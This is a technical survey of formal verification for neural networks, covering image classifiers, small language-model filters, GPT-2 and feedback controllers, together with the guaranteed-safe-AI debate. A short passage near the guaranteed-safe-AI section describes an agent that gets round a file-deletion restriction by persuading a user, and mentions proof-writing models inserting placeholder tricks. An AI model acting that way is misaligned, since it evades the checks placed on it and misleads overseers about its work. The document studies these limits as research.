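Verification is NP-complete, which describes how computation grows in the worst case but doesn't set a maximum network size. Levy and Perl nevertheless derive the limit from it, citing the 2017 work on collision avoidance networks. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) draws a more careful conclusion from the same fact: exact answers can take a lot of computation, so researchers have developed faster bounds that are often good enough.

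The claim is better supported for harder questions. Levy and Perl describe an experiment in which an exact method calculated what proportion of inputs violate a property, rather than only whether any do. It took hours on the 300-neuron collision avoidance networks and timed out after 24 hours on slightly larger ones. Large input sets also remain difficult. Levy and Perl's other objection, that a verifier needs the network's weights, applies to networks of any size. A regulator who can only query a commercial product cannot use these tools, however fast they become. Levy and Perl propose statistical testing instead, which gives a different kind of guarantee.

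### Training networks to be provable

In König's results on ReLU networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the GPU tools settled 2,364 of 2,500 instances. They proved 102 properties and found counterexamples to the other 2,262. Most of the properties were false, which is a more basic problem than speed because developers have to train a different network to fix it, and a better verifier won't help.

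Adversarial training searches for a nearby input that the network gets wrong and trains on it. This makes networks harder to fool but not necessarily easier to verify. Certified training makes the proof part of the training. For each example, it computes a guaranteed lower bound on the margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the score of another label, over the whole set of allowed changes. If the bound is above zero for every other label, the network is provably robust to those changes. Training adjusts the weights to raise these bounds. Since the bounds are computed at every step, they have to be fast to compute, and interval arithmetic is the fastest option.

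Two tiny networks show what this changes. For x between −1 and 1, both of the following compute exactly x:

A: y = ReLU(3x + 10) − ReLU(2x + 10)
B: y = ReLU(x + 10) − 10

In network A, the first neuron lies between 7 and 13 and the second between 8 and 12, so interval arithmetic puts y between −5 and 5. In network B, it puts y between −1 and 1, which is its exact range. Ordinary training does not favour either network, since they give the same outputs, but certified training favours B because its bounds are tighter.

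Here the simpler network costs nothing. On real images, accurate classification seems to need some of the large, opposing weights that interval arithmetic handles badly, so a network that avoids them makes more mistakes. Newer methods therefore compromise. Kaulen trained the six networks behind the 60-instance competition benchmark with one such method, MTL-IBP, which minimises

(1 − λ) × (error on the worst input that a search finds) + λ × (error according to the interval bound).

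The true worst-case error lies between the largest error the search finds and the upper bound, since the search can miss the worst input and the bound can overestimate the error. A larger λ makes the network easier to verify but usually less accurate.

The table breaks down Kaulen's 60,000 checks of these networks with α,β-CROWN, 10,000 per network. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the tool proves local robustness.

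| Images and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts at 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

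The loss of accuracy is severe. Ordinary training can exceed 95% on CIFAR-10, but the normal network for ε = 8/255 gets 5,719 of the 10,000 images right, about 3,800 fewer than a 95% network would. The developer gets proofs for 3,549 images that changing each pixel value by up to 3% will not alter the label. This is a bad trade if the hazard is that a camera misreads ordinary scenes. It could make sense only where deliberate tampering with pixels is a serious threat, and even then a classifier that fails on 43% of normal images would be hard to use.

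The 2,994 timeouts affect how to read the table. At ε = 2/255, we can't tell whether the wide or the normal network is more robust. Their certified accuracies are 60% and 66%, but if every timed-out property is true, the real figures could be as high as 74.6% and 72.6%, respectively. Kaulen concludes that verification is becoming a bottleneck, because better training has little practical value if nobody can establish the resulting guarantees with a reasonable amount of computation.

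The networks for ε = 8/255 had far fewer timeouts than those for ε = 2/255, even though the input sets are much larger. Training for a larger ε apparently produces networks that simple bounds can handle. So the difficulty of a proof depends on the network's training as well as on its architecture and the property.

A developer may also have to train several networks to get a good one. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) concerns how widely certified robustness varies between networks that differ only in their random training seed. A certified accuracy figure from a single network is therefore weak evidence that its training method is better than another.

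### Larger images

One benchmark in the competition, from Collins Aerospace, has much larger inputs than VGG16. Its network takes 1.2 million input values, about as many as a 640 by 640 pixel colour photograph contains. Four tools refuted all six of the benchmark's properties. This shows that the tools can search for counterexamples at that size, but it doesn't show whether they can find proofs.

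Another approach avoids most of the search by limiting how fast the network's output can change. Suppose each label's score can change by at most 1 for each unit of distance between the original image and an altered one. The margin between two scores can then shrink by at most 2 per unit, so a photograph with a margin of 0.5 keeps its label within a distance of 0.25. The proof needs only one run of the network and simple arithmetic, so it scales easily. A 2026 method called LipNeXt aims to extend this approach to models with a billion parameters.

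But these guarantees usually use Euclidean distance, which combines the changes across the whole image. In an image with 150,528 values, changing every value by d moves the image by d × √150,528, or about 388d. A distance of 0.25 allows a uniform change of only 0.00064, about a sixth of the smallest step in an 8-bit image. An attacker who changes only a few pixels can change each one more within the same distance. So a certificate for a billion-parameter network can still cover very little, just as the VGG16 proofs might.

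### Why pixel noise is the usual property

Suppose an emergency braking system must report a pedestrian whenever there is one on the road ahead. The acceptable outputs Y are easy to define as those in which the score for "pedestrian" exceeds a threshold. The input set X would have to contain every image that shows a pedestrian, and nobody can write that set as inequalities on pixel values. A program that could decide whether an image belongs to X would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, so the network would be unnecessary.

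Local robustness avoids the problem because it relies on the safe assumption that small changes to a photograph's pixels do not alter what it shows. But such changes are only a small part of what happens to a camera's images. If a scene brightens by 10% of the full range, every pixel value changes by about 25/255, three times the largest ε in Kaulen's table. Rain, shadows and motion blur change many pixels at once, by large amounts and in related ways. Engineers are least likely to worry about noise that changes each pixel independently.

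The networks in the traffic-sign benchmark use binary weights to save memory and energy, and two of them classify over 95% of German test signs correctly. The proposers chose nine images and five perturbation radii, from 1 to 15, apparently on a scale of 0 to 255. Judging by the order of the instances and their run times, α,β-CROWN found a counterexample for eight of the nine images at a radius of only 3. These counterexamples reveal a real weakness, although finding them did not require a proof.

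But the same networks lose accuracy on ordinary signs from other countries. The largest network's accuracy falls from 96% on German signs to 88% on Belgian and 82% on Chinese ones, even though the proposers kept only the classes that the collections share. Nobody could have predicted this drop from proofs about noise around German photographs. A manufacturer would learn more about the risk of selling the system abroad by testing it on a few hundred Belgian photographs than from any number of such proofs.

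A more relevant property can also be easier to verify. For the brightness example, an engineer can put a small layer in front of the network that adds the same number b to every pixel, and use the verifier to check all b between −0.1 and 0.1. The changes are larger than in the noise properties, but only one input varies instead of thousands. Several benchmarks apply this idea to more complicated changes.

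### Moving the camera

The MetaRoom benchmark covers movements of a robot's camera. Its creators scanned rooms into dense clouds of points, from which they can calculate what the camera would see from a slightly different position. The networks assign one of 20 labels to an image of 32 by 56 pixels. Each property allows the camera either to move forwards and backwards by up to about 0.00001 metres or to rotate by up to about 0.00025 degrees.

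One could cover larger movements by proving many small steps. A range of one centimetre in each direction needs 1,000 steps of this size, which is manageable. A range of one degree in each direction needs 4,000. But covering every combination of the two would require 4 million proofs, which would take 46 days at one second each. A real camera can also move sideways and up or down, and tilt in two other directions.

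The competition version also loses the main advantage of a property with one meaningful input. Its proposers calculated the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes during the movement, and the verifier has to consider every combination of values within those ranges. Most of these combinations are images that no camera position produces. A proof still holds for the real movement, since the larger set contains all of its images. But the six counterexamples the tools found may be false alarms, and an engineer would have to check whether any camera position produces an image close to them.

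Even a complete set of proofs would apply only to the scanned rooms, with the furniture and lighting at the time of the scan, and would depend on the accuracy of the point cloud. They would not show that the robot recognises a chair in another room.

### A generative model in place of the camera

To verify a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway, researchers have replaced the camera with a generative network. This network produces artificial images using the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The images go straight into the steering network, so the verifier can treat the two networks as one, with four inputs instead of thousands of pixels.

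This largely solves the problem of writing down X. An engineer can specify a range of distances from the centre line and a range of heading angles, and the generator translates these into images. The combined network is also easy to verify. In the competition, α,β-CROWN settled all 60 instances, with 59 proofs and one counterexample, and several other tools matched it. Each property requires the steering command to stay close to a simple linear formula, which is a step towards showing that the aircraft stays on the taxiway.

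The proof, however, is about generated images. If G is the generator, c the steering network, p the position, θ the heading error and z the two numbers for the surroundings, the tool proves that

c(G(p, θ, z)) lies in Y for all p, θ and z in the stated ranges.

The aircraft needs c(I) to lie in Y for every real image I that its camera can take. To get from one to the other, someone would have to establish two more things:

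- For every real image at p and θ, some z in the range makes the generator produce an image that differs from it by at most δ in each pixel.
- The steering command stays in Y when any generated image changes by up to δ in each pixel.

A verifier can check the second condition, at least when δ is small, because it is a noise property applied to generated images. It can't check the first, because the set of real images again has no formula. Engineers can only test the first condition on photographs they have. The generator has just two numbers to describe the surroundings, so it is unlikely to reproduce every combination of weather, time of day, worn paint and other vehicles. If a real image has a puddle and the closest generated image doesn't, δ may have to be so large that the second condition fails. This approach replaces the problem of specifying perception with the problem of showing that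 a generator is faithful. That may still be progress, because a team can measure δ on new photographs to find where the generator is poor.

Another benchmark combines a generator, which produces images of a vehicle at a requested distance, with a second network that estimates the distance from the image. Each property requires the estimate to agree with the requested distance. The best tools proved eight of the 21 properties and refuted 12. But the developers trained the two networks together, so a proof shows only that they are consistent with each other. If the generator draws every car 20% too large and the second network has learned to compensate, the proof will succeed but the estimates for real photographs will be wrong. When a tool finds a counterexample, either network could be at fault.

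The distribution-shift benchmark uses a generator that takes a handwritten digit and a few numbers describing how to distort it, and returns a slanted version. The developers trained it on examples of slanted digits instead of programming a formula. The network has 792 inputs, 784 for the digit and eight for the distortion. Six tools settled all 72 instances, proving 64 and finding counterexamples to eight.

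Slanting is a good test case because a simple formula can produce it exactly, so researchers can compare the generator's images with the correct ones. But where such a formula exists, the verifier could use it directly, without the generator. A learned generator is most useful for changes like snow or fog, which have no simple formula, but its accuracy is also hardest to check for these changes. A proof that uses a learned generator for fog covers whatever the training examples had in common, within the chosen range of distortions.

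### Detecting objects

Many safety functions also require an object's location. The competition tests this on its reduced version of the detector YOLOv2, whose input images have one sixty-fourth the area of the original's usual input. For each of 169 grid cells, the network outputs five boxes, each with a confidence score, a position and a label. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 properties and left six undecided.

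Each property requires that, under small changes to the pixels, at least one box still predicts the right object with enough confidence. This is closer to what a braking system needs than a requirement that the image's label stay the same, because it rules out a detected pedestrian vanishing due to noise. As described, however, the property does not require the box to be in the right place or limit the number of false detections, which can also cause a collision if the car brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there.

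The proof also covers only the network's raw output. A complete detector then removes duplicate boxes and passes the rest to software that tracks objects from one frame to the next. An error in these later steps could discard the box that the proof guarantees. But a tracker can often tolerate a missed detection in a single frame, so a counterexample for one image does not show that the car would fail to brake. To find out whether it would, an engineer would have to analyse a sequence of images together with the car's movement.

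## Language models

Verifiers can so far prove very little about large language models, the systems behind chatbots and the focus of most public concern about AI. These models read text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turn each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and predict the next token. The competition's language benchmark, safeNLP, consists of two networks with about 4,000 parameters each. The more ambitious recent attempts mostly concern GPT-2, a 2019 model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters.

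### A filter that reads 30 numbers

The safeNLP networks are filters that could screen messages before they reach a larger chatbot. One should recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other is for medical queries. Ladner and colleagues describe how the proposers built each property:

1. They took a sentence that the filter should catch, such as "Are you a robot?"
2. They made variants by changing letters and words, and by having a language model called Vicuna rephrase the sentence.
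3. Another language model, Sentence-BERT, turned each variant into an embedding, which they reduced to 30 numbers.
4. They drew the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all the variants.
5. The verifier has to prove that the filter gives the right label at every point in the box.

The filter has a single hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons, so today's best tools settle these questions easily. But proving a property for a box of input vectors does not prove it for sentences.

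Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with "Are you a robot?" at (0.2, 0.8) and "Am I talking to a person?" at (0.8, 0.2). The smallest box around them runs from 0.2 to 0.8 in both directions. If a user types "Is there a human on this line?" and it lands at (0.9, 0.3), the proof doesn't cover it. The box also includes the corner (0.8, 0.8), which is far from both sentences. If "Do you like robots?" lands there, the filter will wrongly block it, because the proof guarantees that the filter blocks everything in the box.

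New phrasings miss the box more easily when there are 30 numbers. Suppose the box encloses n variants, and one more variant comes from the same source. In any one dimension, the new value is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 values, so it falls between the old extremes with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1). If the 30 dimensions were independent, the chance of landing in the box would be

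((n − 1)/(n + 1))³⁰,

which is 5% for 20 variants and 55% for 100. The dimensions are unlikely to be fully independent, so the true chances are probably higher, but users also don't phrase their questions the way a variant generator does. A developer could collect a few hundred real questions and count how many land in a proved box. The safety claim would then depend on that sample as much as on the proof.

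The proof also doesn't cover Sentence-BERT, the large model that converts each sentence into an embedding. The benchmark takes those embeddings as given. If a typo moves the embedding of "Are you a robot?" outside the box, the filter may miss the question, no matter how many boxes the verifier has proved.

### Next-token predictions of GPT-2

To verify a language model itself, a tool has to follow the token embeddings through every layer. In *NLP Verification*, the study behind safeNLP, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) review earlier attempts to do this for text classifiers and find that zonotopes give much tighter bounds than intervals, so they can handle deeper networks. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) uses zonotopes in a framework for certifying the fairness of language models. In *ZonoGPT* (2026), Duong, Le and Nguyen, from the group behind the verifier NeuralSAT, work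 towards a similar representation for large GPT models.

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the first verification of GPT-2 from input to output. They asked whether the model's most likely next token stays the same when every number in the prompt's embeddings can change by up to 0.002. They also asked, more narrowly, whether the token that receives the most attention in a single attention head stays the same.

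| Model | What must not change | Largest change (ε) | Certified | No counterexample found | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | Whether a film review counts as positive | 0.002 | 95% | 98% | 0.7 s |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Next token, against its 19 closest rivals | 0.002 | 90% (45 of 50) | 90% | 18 s |
| The same | Next token, against the whole vocabulary | 0.002 | 40% (20 of 50) | – | – |
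| The same | Most-attended token in the second layer | 0.001 | 48% | 78% | 22 s |
| GPT-2 medium, 355 million parameters | Most-attended token in the second layer | 0.0005 | 41% | 91% | 2,700 s |

The method does better than older ones partly because it accounts for attention weights adding up to 1. CROWN, a standard form of bound propagation, certified only 0.2% on the second layer of the smaller GPT-2.

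However, most of these certificates are not strict proofs. To get through several layers, the method replaces the network near the prompt with a linear function and adds an error term. For a single input x and a small change d,

f(x + d) = f(x) + f′(x)·d + error.

A proof needs a guaranteed limit on the error. Zhang and colleagues have a formula for one, but they get tighter results by estimating the error from samples and multiplying it by a safety factor, which is 2 for GPT-2's predictions. A search for counterexamples in 450 cases did not contradict any certificate, but a sharp bend between samples could make the true error larger than the estimate. Only their first-layer results do not rely on this estimate.

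The input set is an even bigger limitation. A change of 0.002 is about 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the only text in the set around a prompt is the prompt itself. The other points are lists of numbers that don't correspond to any text, whereas a slightly noisy photograph is a possible input to an image model. A developer only has to run GPT-2 once to learn what it predicts for that prompt. The result could matter to someone who wants to store the embeddings with less precision, but it doesn't protect against reworded requests.

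The number of possible prompts is also enormous. The published sizes imply that the second-layer experiments used eight-token prompts. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 4 × 10³⁷ possible prompts of that length.

A stable next token is not a safety requirement. After "The capital of France is", a different next word would probably be a mistake, but after "My favourite food is", dozens of words are fine. Whether an answer is harmful usually depends on many tokens together, and each token the model produces becomes part of the input for the next one.

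In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) build sets that contain real alternatives to a sentence by enclosing the embeddings of each word's synonyms in a convex hull. If ten words have five options each, a single set for the sentence covers all 9.8 million combinations. But they concede that verifiers do not yet scale to propagating such a set through the full model. Instead, they run altered sentences through the model, enclose the resulting values at each layer, and verify a property of that layer alone. The result holds for all values within the enclosure, but another rewording could produce values outside it.

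They hope to join such results into a proof about the whole model. This would work if the output set proved for each block of layers fit inside the input set assumed for the next block. At present the sets do not fit. For one layer of GPT-2, the assumed set is about five times too small.

Many properties that would be useful to prove about GPT-2 are false, so a faster verifier would not be enough, as with ordinary image classifiers. For example, replacing a single word with a synonym changed its predicted next token in 21% of cases.

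Statistical guarantees are easier to obtain. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) certifies that a model fails on at most a stated fraction, such as one in ten, of the variants of a given prompt. Even this had limited success on unmodified models, though training them further to be less sensitive to such variations helped. Such a guarantee is useful against accidental typos but of little use against an attacker, who can keep trying variants until one makes the model fail.

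### Proofs that use an understanding of the model

Bound propagation works through a network's operations without using any knowledge of what the network has learned. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what computation a network has learned, and Gross, Agrawal and colleagues used this kind of knowledge to shorten proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They studied tiny transformers that read a few numbers and output the largest, and proved a lower limit on accuracy over all possible inputs, not just those near test points.

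A simplified case shows how understanding helps. Suppose the network reads four numbers, each with 64 possible values. Running it on every input takes 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, runs. But suppose researchers have discovered that it gives each value a score s and pays attention to it in proportion to eˢ. They can then check that the score rises by at least 5 from each value to the next, which takes only 63 comparisons. On any input, a smaller number now gets at most e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, as much attention as the largest one. The largest therefore gets at least

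1/(1 + 3 × 0.0067) = 98%

of the attention. It remains to show that the other 2% cannot change the output.

Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network. They also found an obstacle to extending such proofs to larger models. An explanation never accounts for every weight, and the proof has to allow for the worst case in whatever the explanation leaves out. Even if the unexplained effects mostly cancel out in practice, their worst cases add up from one part of the network to the next and loosen the bound.

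*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) avoids some of this difficulty by changing the model. It takes a small mechanism in GPT-2 that has three connections and handles quotation marks, replaces it with a short symbolic program, and then adjusts the model around it. The proofs show that the new mechanism matches a reference program on 1,280 fixed prompts, that each of the three connections is necessary, and that small continuous changes do not alter the choice among a few candidate tokens. The paper acknowledges that these proofs do not verify the original GPT-2. A developer could check the answers to the 1,280 prompts by running the model. The proofs add information about why the answers are right, but to get it a developer would have to accept a modified model.

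Verifiers can also test whether an explanation is right. Earlier interpretability research identified two attention heads in GPT-2's first layer that detect repeated names. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 sentences, allowing changes of up to 0.0005. They could certify that one head's most-attended token stayed the same in all 60 sentences, but could do this for the other head in only one. Two heads with the same label can therefore differ greatly in robustness, although a missing certificate does not prove that the behaviour changes.

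Researchers often explain a layer of a language model by training a simpler stand-in network to copy it using features that people can label. A safety auditor could read these labels to decide whether a request is dangerous. In an example from Ladner and Althoff, a request about growing a pathogen activates features about pathogens, but a slightly reworded version activates features about workplace culture. In one type of stand-in for GPT-2, swapping one word for a synonym left only eight or nine of the 20 strongest features in place in the worst layer.

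They then used a verifier to prove a limit on how far each stand-in's output can be from that of the layer it imitates. The limit was larger for later layers. Counterexample searches also found larger errors there, so loose bounds can't fully explain the increase. Retraining one stand-in with the verifier's bounds reduced the proved limit by about 90%, but only two or three of its 20 strongest features provably stayed among the strongest after rewording. This use of verification is more practical than proving next-token stability, because it can show an auditor when not to rely on a particular explanation.

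### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue that AI systems should come with quantitative safety guarantees. Their approach has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that world model.

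Safety assurance is sometimes possible without a proof about a network's weights. An AI system could propose a plan together with a proof that the plan meets a specification, and a small trusted program could check the proof before anyone carries out the plan. This could work even if nobody understood how the network produced the plan.

Andrew Dickson makes the case against formal verification in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Proofs apply to mathematical models, and Dickson argues that the most worrying threats are too complex to model. Dickson also argues that nobody could measure the state of the world precisely enough for a proof to hold in the real world, and doubts that progress in AI will remove these obstacles in time.

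Missing specifications are a serious problem for chatbots. "Do not help anyone build a weapon" has no mathematical definition, and the same paragraph of chemistry can be part of a school lesson or of instructions for making a weapon. Even specifications for ordinary programs can be too weak. A sorting program that only has to return a list in ascending order can meet its specification by always returning an empty list. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) inspected a sample of formal specifications for short programs and found a handful that trivial solutions would satisfy.

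But some restrictions are easy to write down, such as forbidding an AI agent to delete files outside its own folder or spend more than $100. An ordinary program between the agent and the computer can enforce such rules, and engineers can verify that program without analysing the neural network. Supporters can fairly call this a guarantee about an AI system, but it covers only what passes through the program, so an agent that cannot delete a file may still persuade a user to delete it.

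The argument about world models also depends on the claim being proved. Engineers need only a model of a DNA synthesis machine to prove that it refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens, but to prove that no sequence it accepts could hurt anyone, they would need a model of human biology that nobody has. Supporters can reply that engineers build safe bridges with approximate models and generous margins. This approach is riskier for an AI system that looks for the most effective plan allowed by a world model, because that plan may well exploit a mistake in the model. In proofs about software, the mistake could be an omission, such as leaving out response time, which can reveal a password even when the program is provably correct.

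The resources proofs require are a weaker objection than they were in 2024, at least for proofs about programs and plans, but the objection still applies to proofs about networks. Zhang and colleagues needed about 120 times as long per input for GPT-2 medium as for a version about a third of its size, and they allowed smaller changes to the input for the larger model. The proposal is therefore most plausible where the proof concerns a clearly defined action or a small program around the model, and least plausible where it must cover everything a general-purpose chatbot might write.

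### Proofs written by AI

AI systems became much better at writing mathematical proofs in 2026. When a language model proves a theorem or writes a program with a proof of correctness, a separate proof checker rejects the proof if it is wrong, so nobody has to trust the model. But the proof is about the theorem or program, not the model, so it is not evidence of how the model will behave in its next conversation.

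In September 2025, Bursuc and colleagues gave language models formal specifications and asked them to write code and prove that it met those specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, three systems that check such proofs by computer. On a simpler Dafny task, success had risen from 68% to 96% within about a year. The researchers also had to screen the answers for tricks, such as leaving a placeholder where the proof should be.

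The most direct way this progress can help neural network verification is by making verifiers more trustworthy. A bound propagation tool contains a rule for each operation, such as the straight lines that bound ReLU, and a mistake in one rule can invalidate every proof that uses it. Gu, Singh and Singh investigate whether language models can write such rules and prove them sound. Ladner and Althoff used AI tools to formalise their own proofs in Lean, where a computer checked them. If an agent wrote machine-checked proofs of a verifier's rules along with its code, this could address the main doubt about Vibecheck, the competition's AI-written verifier.

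AI could also help to find compact proofs. People had to work out how the tiny transformers found the largest number before they could shorten the proofs, and doing this by hand is infeasible for a large model. An AI system that is good at both mathematics and interpretability might find regularities that people would miss. Nobody has yet shown that this works for a full language model, and the leftover errors that Gross and colleagues identified could still make the bounds useless.

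The third way is to have a language model write ordinary code with a proof, and then run only the code instead of the network. A company could do this for a program that checks that an order stays within a customer's credit limit. The method works for any task that someone can specify completely. But people use language models largely for tasks that nobody can specify completely, such as answering a patient's question. For those tasks, someone still has to decide what to prove, even if models get better at writing proofs.

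## Controllers in a feedback loop: cooling towers, drones, power grids and drug doses

Networks that control machines are far smaller than language models, and their requirements are easier to state, such as keeping a temperature below a limit or returning a drone to hovering. But these requirements describe behavior over time, whereas most of the proofs discussed so far cover a single run of a network. A controller runs repeatedly, and each output changes the machine's state, which becomes the next input.

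### Why a proof about one run is not enough

Consider a chemical tank that drifts away from its target temperature unless something corrects it. Let x be the deviation from the target in degrees. Once a minute, a network reads x and outputs a heating or cooling command u, and a minute later the deviation is

x′ = 1.2x + u.

Suppose the network computes u = −2.5x. A verifier can prove that it meets the seemingly sensible requirement of always cooling a tank that is too hot and heating one that is too cold. But the tank then follows x′ = −1.3x, so the network overcorrects every time and each error is larger than the last. If the tank starts 1 degree too hot, it is 1.3 degrees too cold a minute later, then 1.69 degrees too hot, and after 20 minutes it is 190 degrees too hot.

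In a tank where the same commands have half the effect, the deviation follows x′ = 1.2x − 1.25x = −0.05x and almost vanishes within a minute. The network is identical in both tanks, so no property of the network alone distinguishes the safe system from the dangerous one. A proof about the system has to include a model of the plant (the machine or process under control), and the proof is only as reliable as that model.

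### Following every possible state

Reachability analysis starts from the set of the system's possible starting states. It computes a set that contains every state the system can be in after one control step, uses that set as the new starting point, and repeats. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for that many steps. Any error in a set must make it too large rather than too small, and the excess can build up because each step starts from the previous step's enlarged set.

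Suppose a better network controls the tank, with u = 0.7·ReLU(−x) − 0.7·ReLU(x). This equals −0.7x, so the deviation halves every minute. The table shows the largest deviation that each method allows if the tank starts within 1 degree of its target.

| Method | After 1 step | After 5 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1.9 | 24.8 | 613 |
| Straight-line bounds | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
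| Straight-line bounds, split at x = 0 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

Interval arithmetic adds the largest drift, 1.2, to the largest command, 0.7, although the two always have opposite signs. The calculated range therefore grows rapidly even though the tank is stable. Splitting the problem at zero gives the true range.

The equations for real plants also contain curved functions and products of variables. Tools usually approximate the motion over a short time with a polynomial and add an interval that is guaranteed to contain the error. They then have to combine the result with the bounds on the network while keeping track of which quantities depend on each other.

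### What the tools solved in 2026

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools attempted 12 such systems in ARCH-COMP, the sister competition to VNN-COMP. The tools were CORA, CROWN-Reach (an extension of α,β-CROWN), immrax and JuliaReach.

| System | State variables | Time covered | Control steps | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 50 | proved |
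| Cart with a rotating weight, three controllers | 4 | 5 or 20 s | 10 or 20 | all proved |
| Simple car | 4 | 10 s | 50 | proved |
| Aircraft climb and descent advice, eight variants | 3, plus the last advisory | 10 s | 10 | 3 proved, 5 refuted |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s | 20 | proved |
| Double pendulum, two controllers | 4 | 0.4 or 1 s | 20 | 1 proved, 1 refuted |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | 20 | refuted |
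| Attitude of a rotating body | 6 | 3 s | 30 | proved |
| Quadrotor drone | 12 | 5 s | 50 | proved |
| Robot navigation, two controllers | 4 | 6 s | 30 | both proved |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | 40 | undecided |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 10 s | 500 | proved only for a smaller starting set |

No network in the competition has more than a thousand neurons, so the difficulty comes from the feedback loop. The cart-pole controller acts 50 times a second, so a tool has to analyze 500 steps without letting its overestimate of the reachable states build up. CORA managed this only after shrinking the range of each starting variable to 40% of its original width, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume.

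In the docking benchmark, the permitted speed rises with the distance to the other spacecraft. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failure to this nonlinear requirement. The narrow margin probably contributes too. At the nearest corner of the starting region, the fastest permitted starting speed is 0.396 m/s and the limit is 0.403 m/s, so even a slight overestimate makes the proof fail. JuliaReach succeeded when it halved the range of starting velocities.

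The choice of tool also matters. CORA proved the drone property in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach could prove it only for a starting set 100 times narrower in each of the six variables not held fixed. An engineer who tried only one tool might wrongly conclude that the property can't be verified.

How a controller is trained can make it easier to verify, as with image networks. The two navigation controllers have the same architecture, but the developers trained one on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the ordinary controller and about two seconds to verify the one trained on sets.

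The proofs cover narrow scenarios. In the cruise control benchmark, the car starts 79 to 100 metres behind another one, and each car's starting speed varies by only 0.2 m/s. The car in front brakes at up to about 2 m/s², roughly a quarter of the deceleration in an emergency stop. The drone starts level and not rotating, so the proof doesn't cover recovery from a gust that tips it over.

Two results depend on easily overlooked details of the plant model. Most tools model the pendulum's controller as reading the state every 0.05 seconds and holding its command in between, and they prove the property. immrax models the command as changing continuously, and the same network then violates the property. A developer who moved this controller to a faster computer might therefore lose the guarantee.

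In the aircraft benchmark, the controlled system includes a pilot. The requirement covers every acceleration the pilot may choose in response to the advice, but the tools checked only two fixed strategies: always choosing the middle of the permitted range, or always choosing the value that brings the aircraft closer together. For one starting vertical speed, the aircraft stay apart under the first strategy but come too close under the second. Even the second strategy might not be the worst case, because a choice that brings the aircraft closer now can trigger stronger advice a second later.

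The field has advanced slowly on these problems. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) tested five tools on the same 12 benchmarks, which were already a year old. The four tools that returned in 2026 reached essentially the same verdicts. The main gain was speed. JuliaReach, for example, cut its time on one double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

### Certificates that cover all time

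A reachability proof normally ends with its last step. For a guarantee without a time limit, engineers look for a certificate function, which assigns a number to every state. A barrier function B shows that the system never enters an unsafe state. It must meet three conditions:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 in every state where the system may start.
2. B(x) > 0 in every unsafe state.
3. Whenever B(x) ≤ 0, the next state x′ also satisfies B(x′) ≤ 0.

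The third condition concerns a single step, but it applies again after every step, so the system can never cross the boundary. A Lyapunov function V shows that the system settles at its target. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it must fall at every step:

V(x′) < V(x) for every x in the region except the target.

The region has to be one that the system cannot leave, such as all states where V is below a fixed value.

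Suppose the tank's heater and cooler have limited power, so the command is −0.7x, limited to the range from −1 to 1. Deviations of more than 4 degrees are unsafe. With B(x) = |x| − 4, the third condition requires that |x′| ≤ 4 whenever |x| ≤ 4. The worst case is x = 4, where the cooler runs at full power and x′ = 4.8 − 1 = 3.8, so the condition holds. ReLU neurons can express the absolute value, the power limit and the tank equation, so a verifier can treat the whole condition as a property of one network.

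Using V(x) = |x|, we can prove that the tank also settles at its target from any deviation below 5 degrees. Above that, the cooler is too weak to bring the temperature back down. A tank that starts 6 degrees too hot goes to 6.2, then 6.44, and keeps getting hotter. If the verifier checks deviations up to 10 degrees, it can return x = 6 as a counterexample, which reflects a real danger.

But a counterexample can also mean that the engineer chose a bad certificate. As a pendulum slowly comes to rest, its angle from vertical still rises and falls with each swing. An engineer who used the angle alone as V would get a counterexample even though the system is stable.

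The result still depends on the plant model. If the tank's drift factor were 1.3 instead of 1.2, a deviation of 4 degrees would grow to 4.2 and the barrier would fail. This barrier works for any factor up to 1.25, so engineers can allow for some uncertainty by including a range of factors in the property, but they then need measurements that justify that range.

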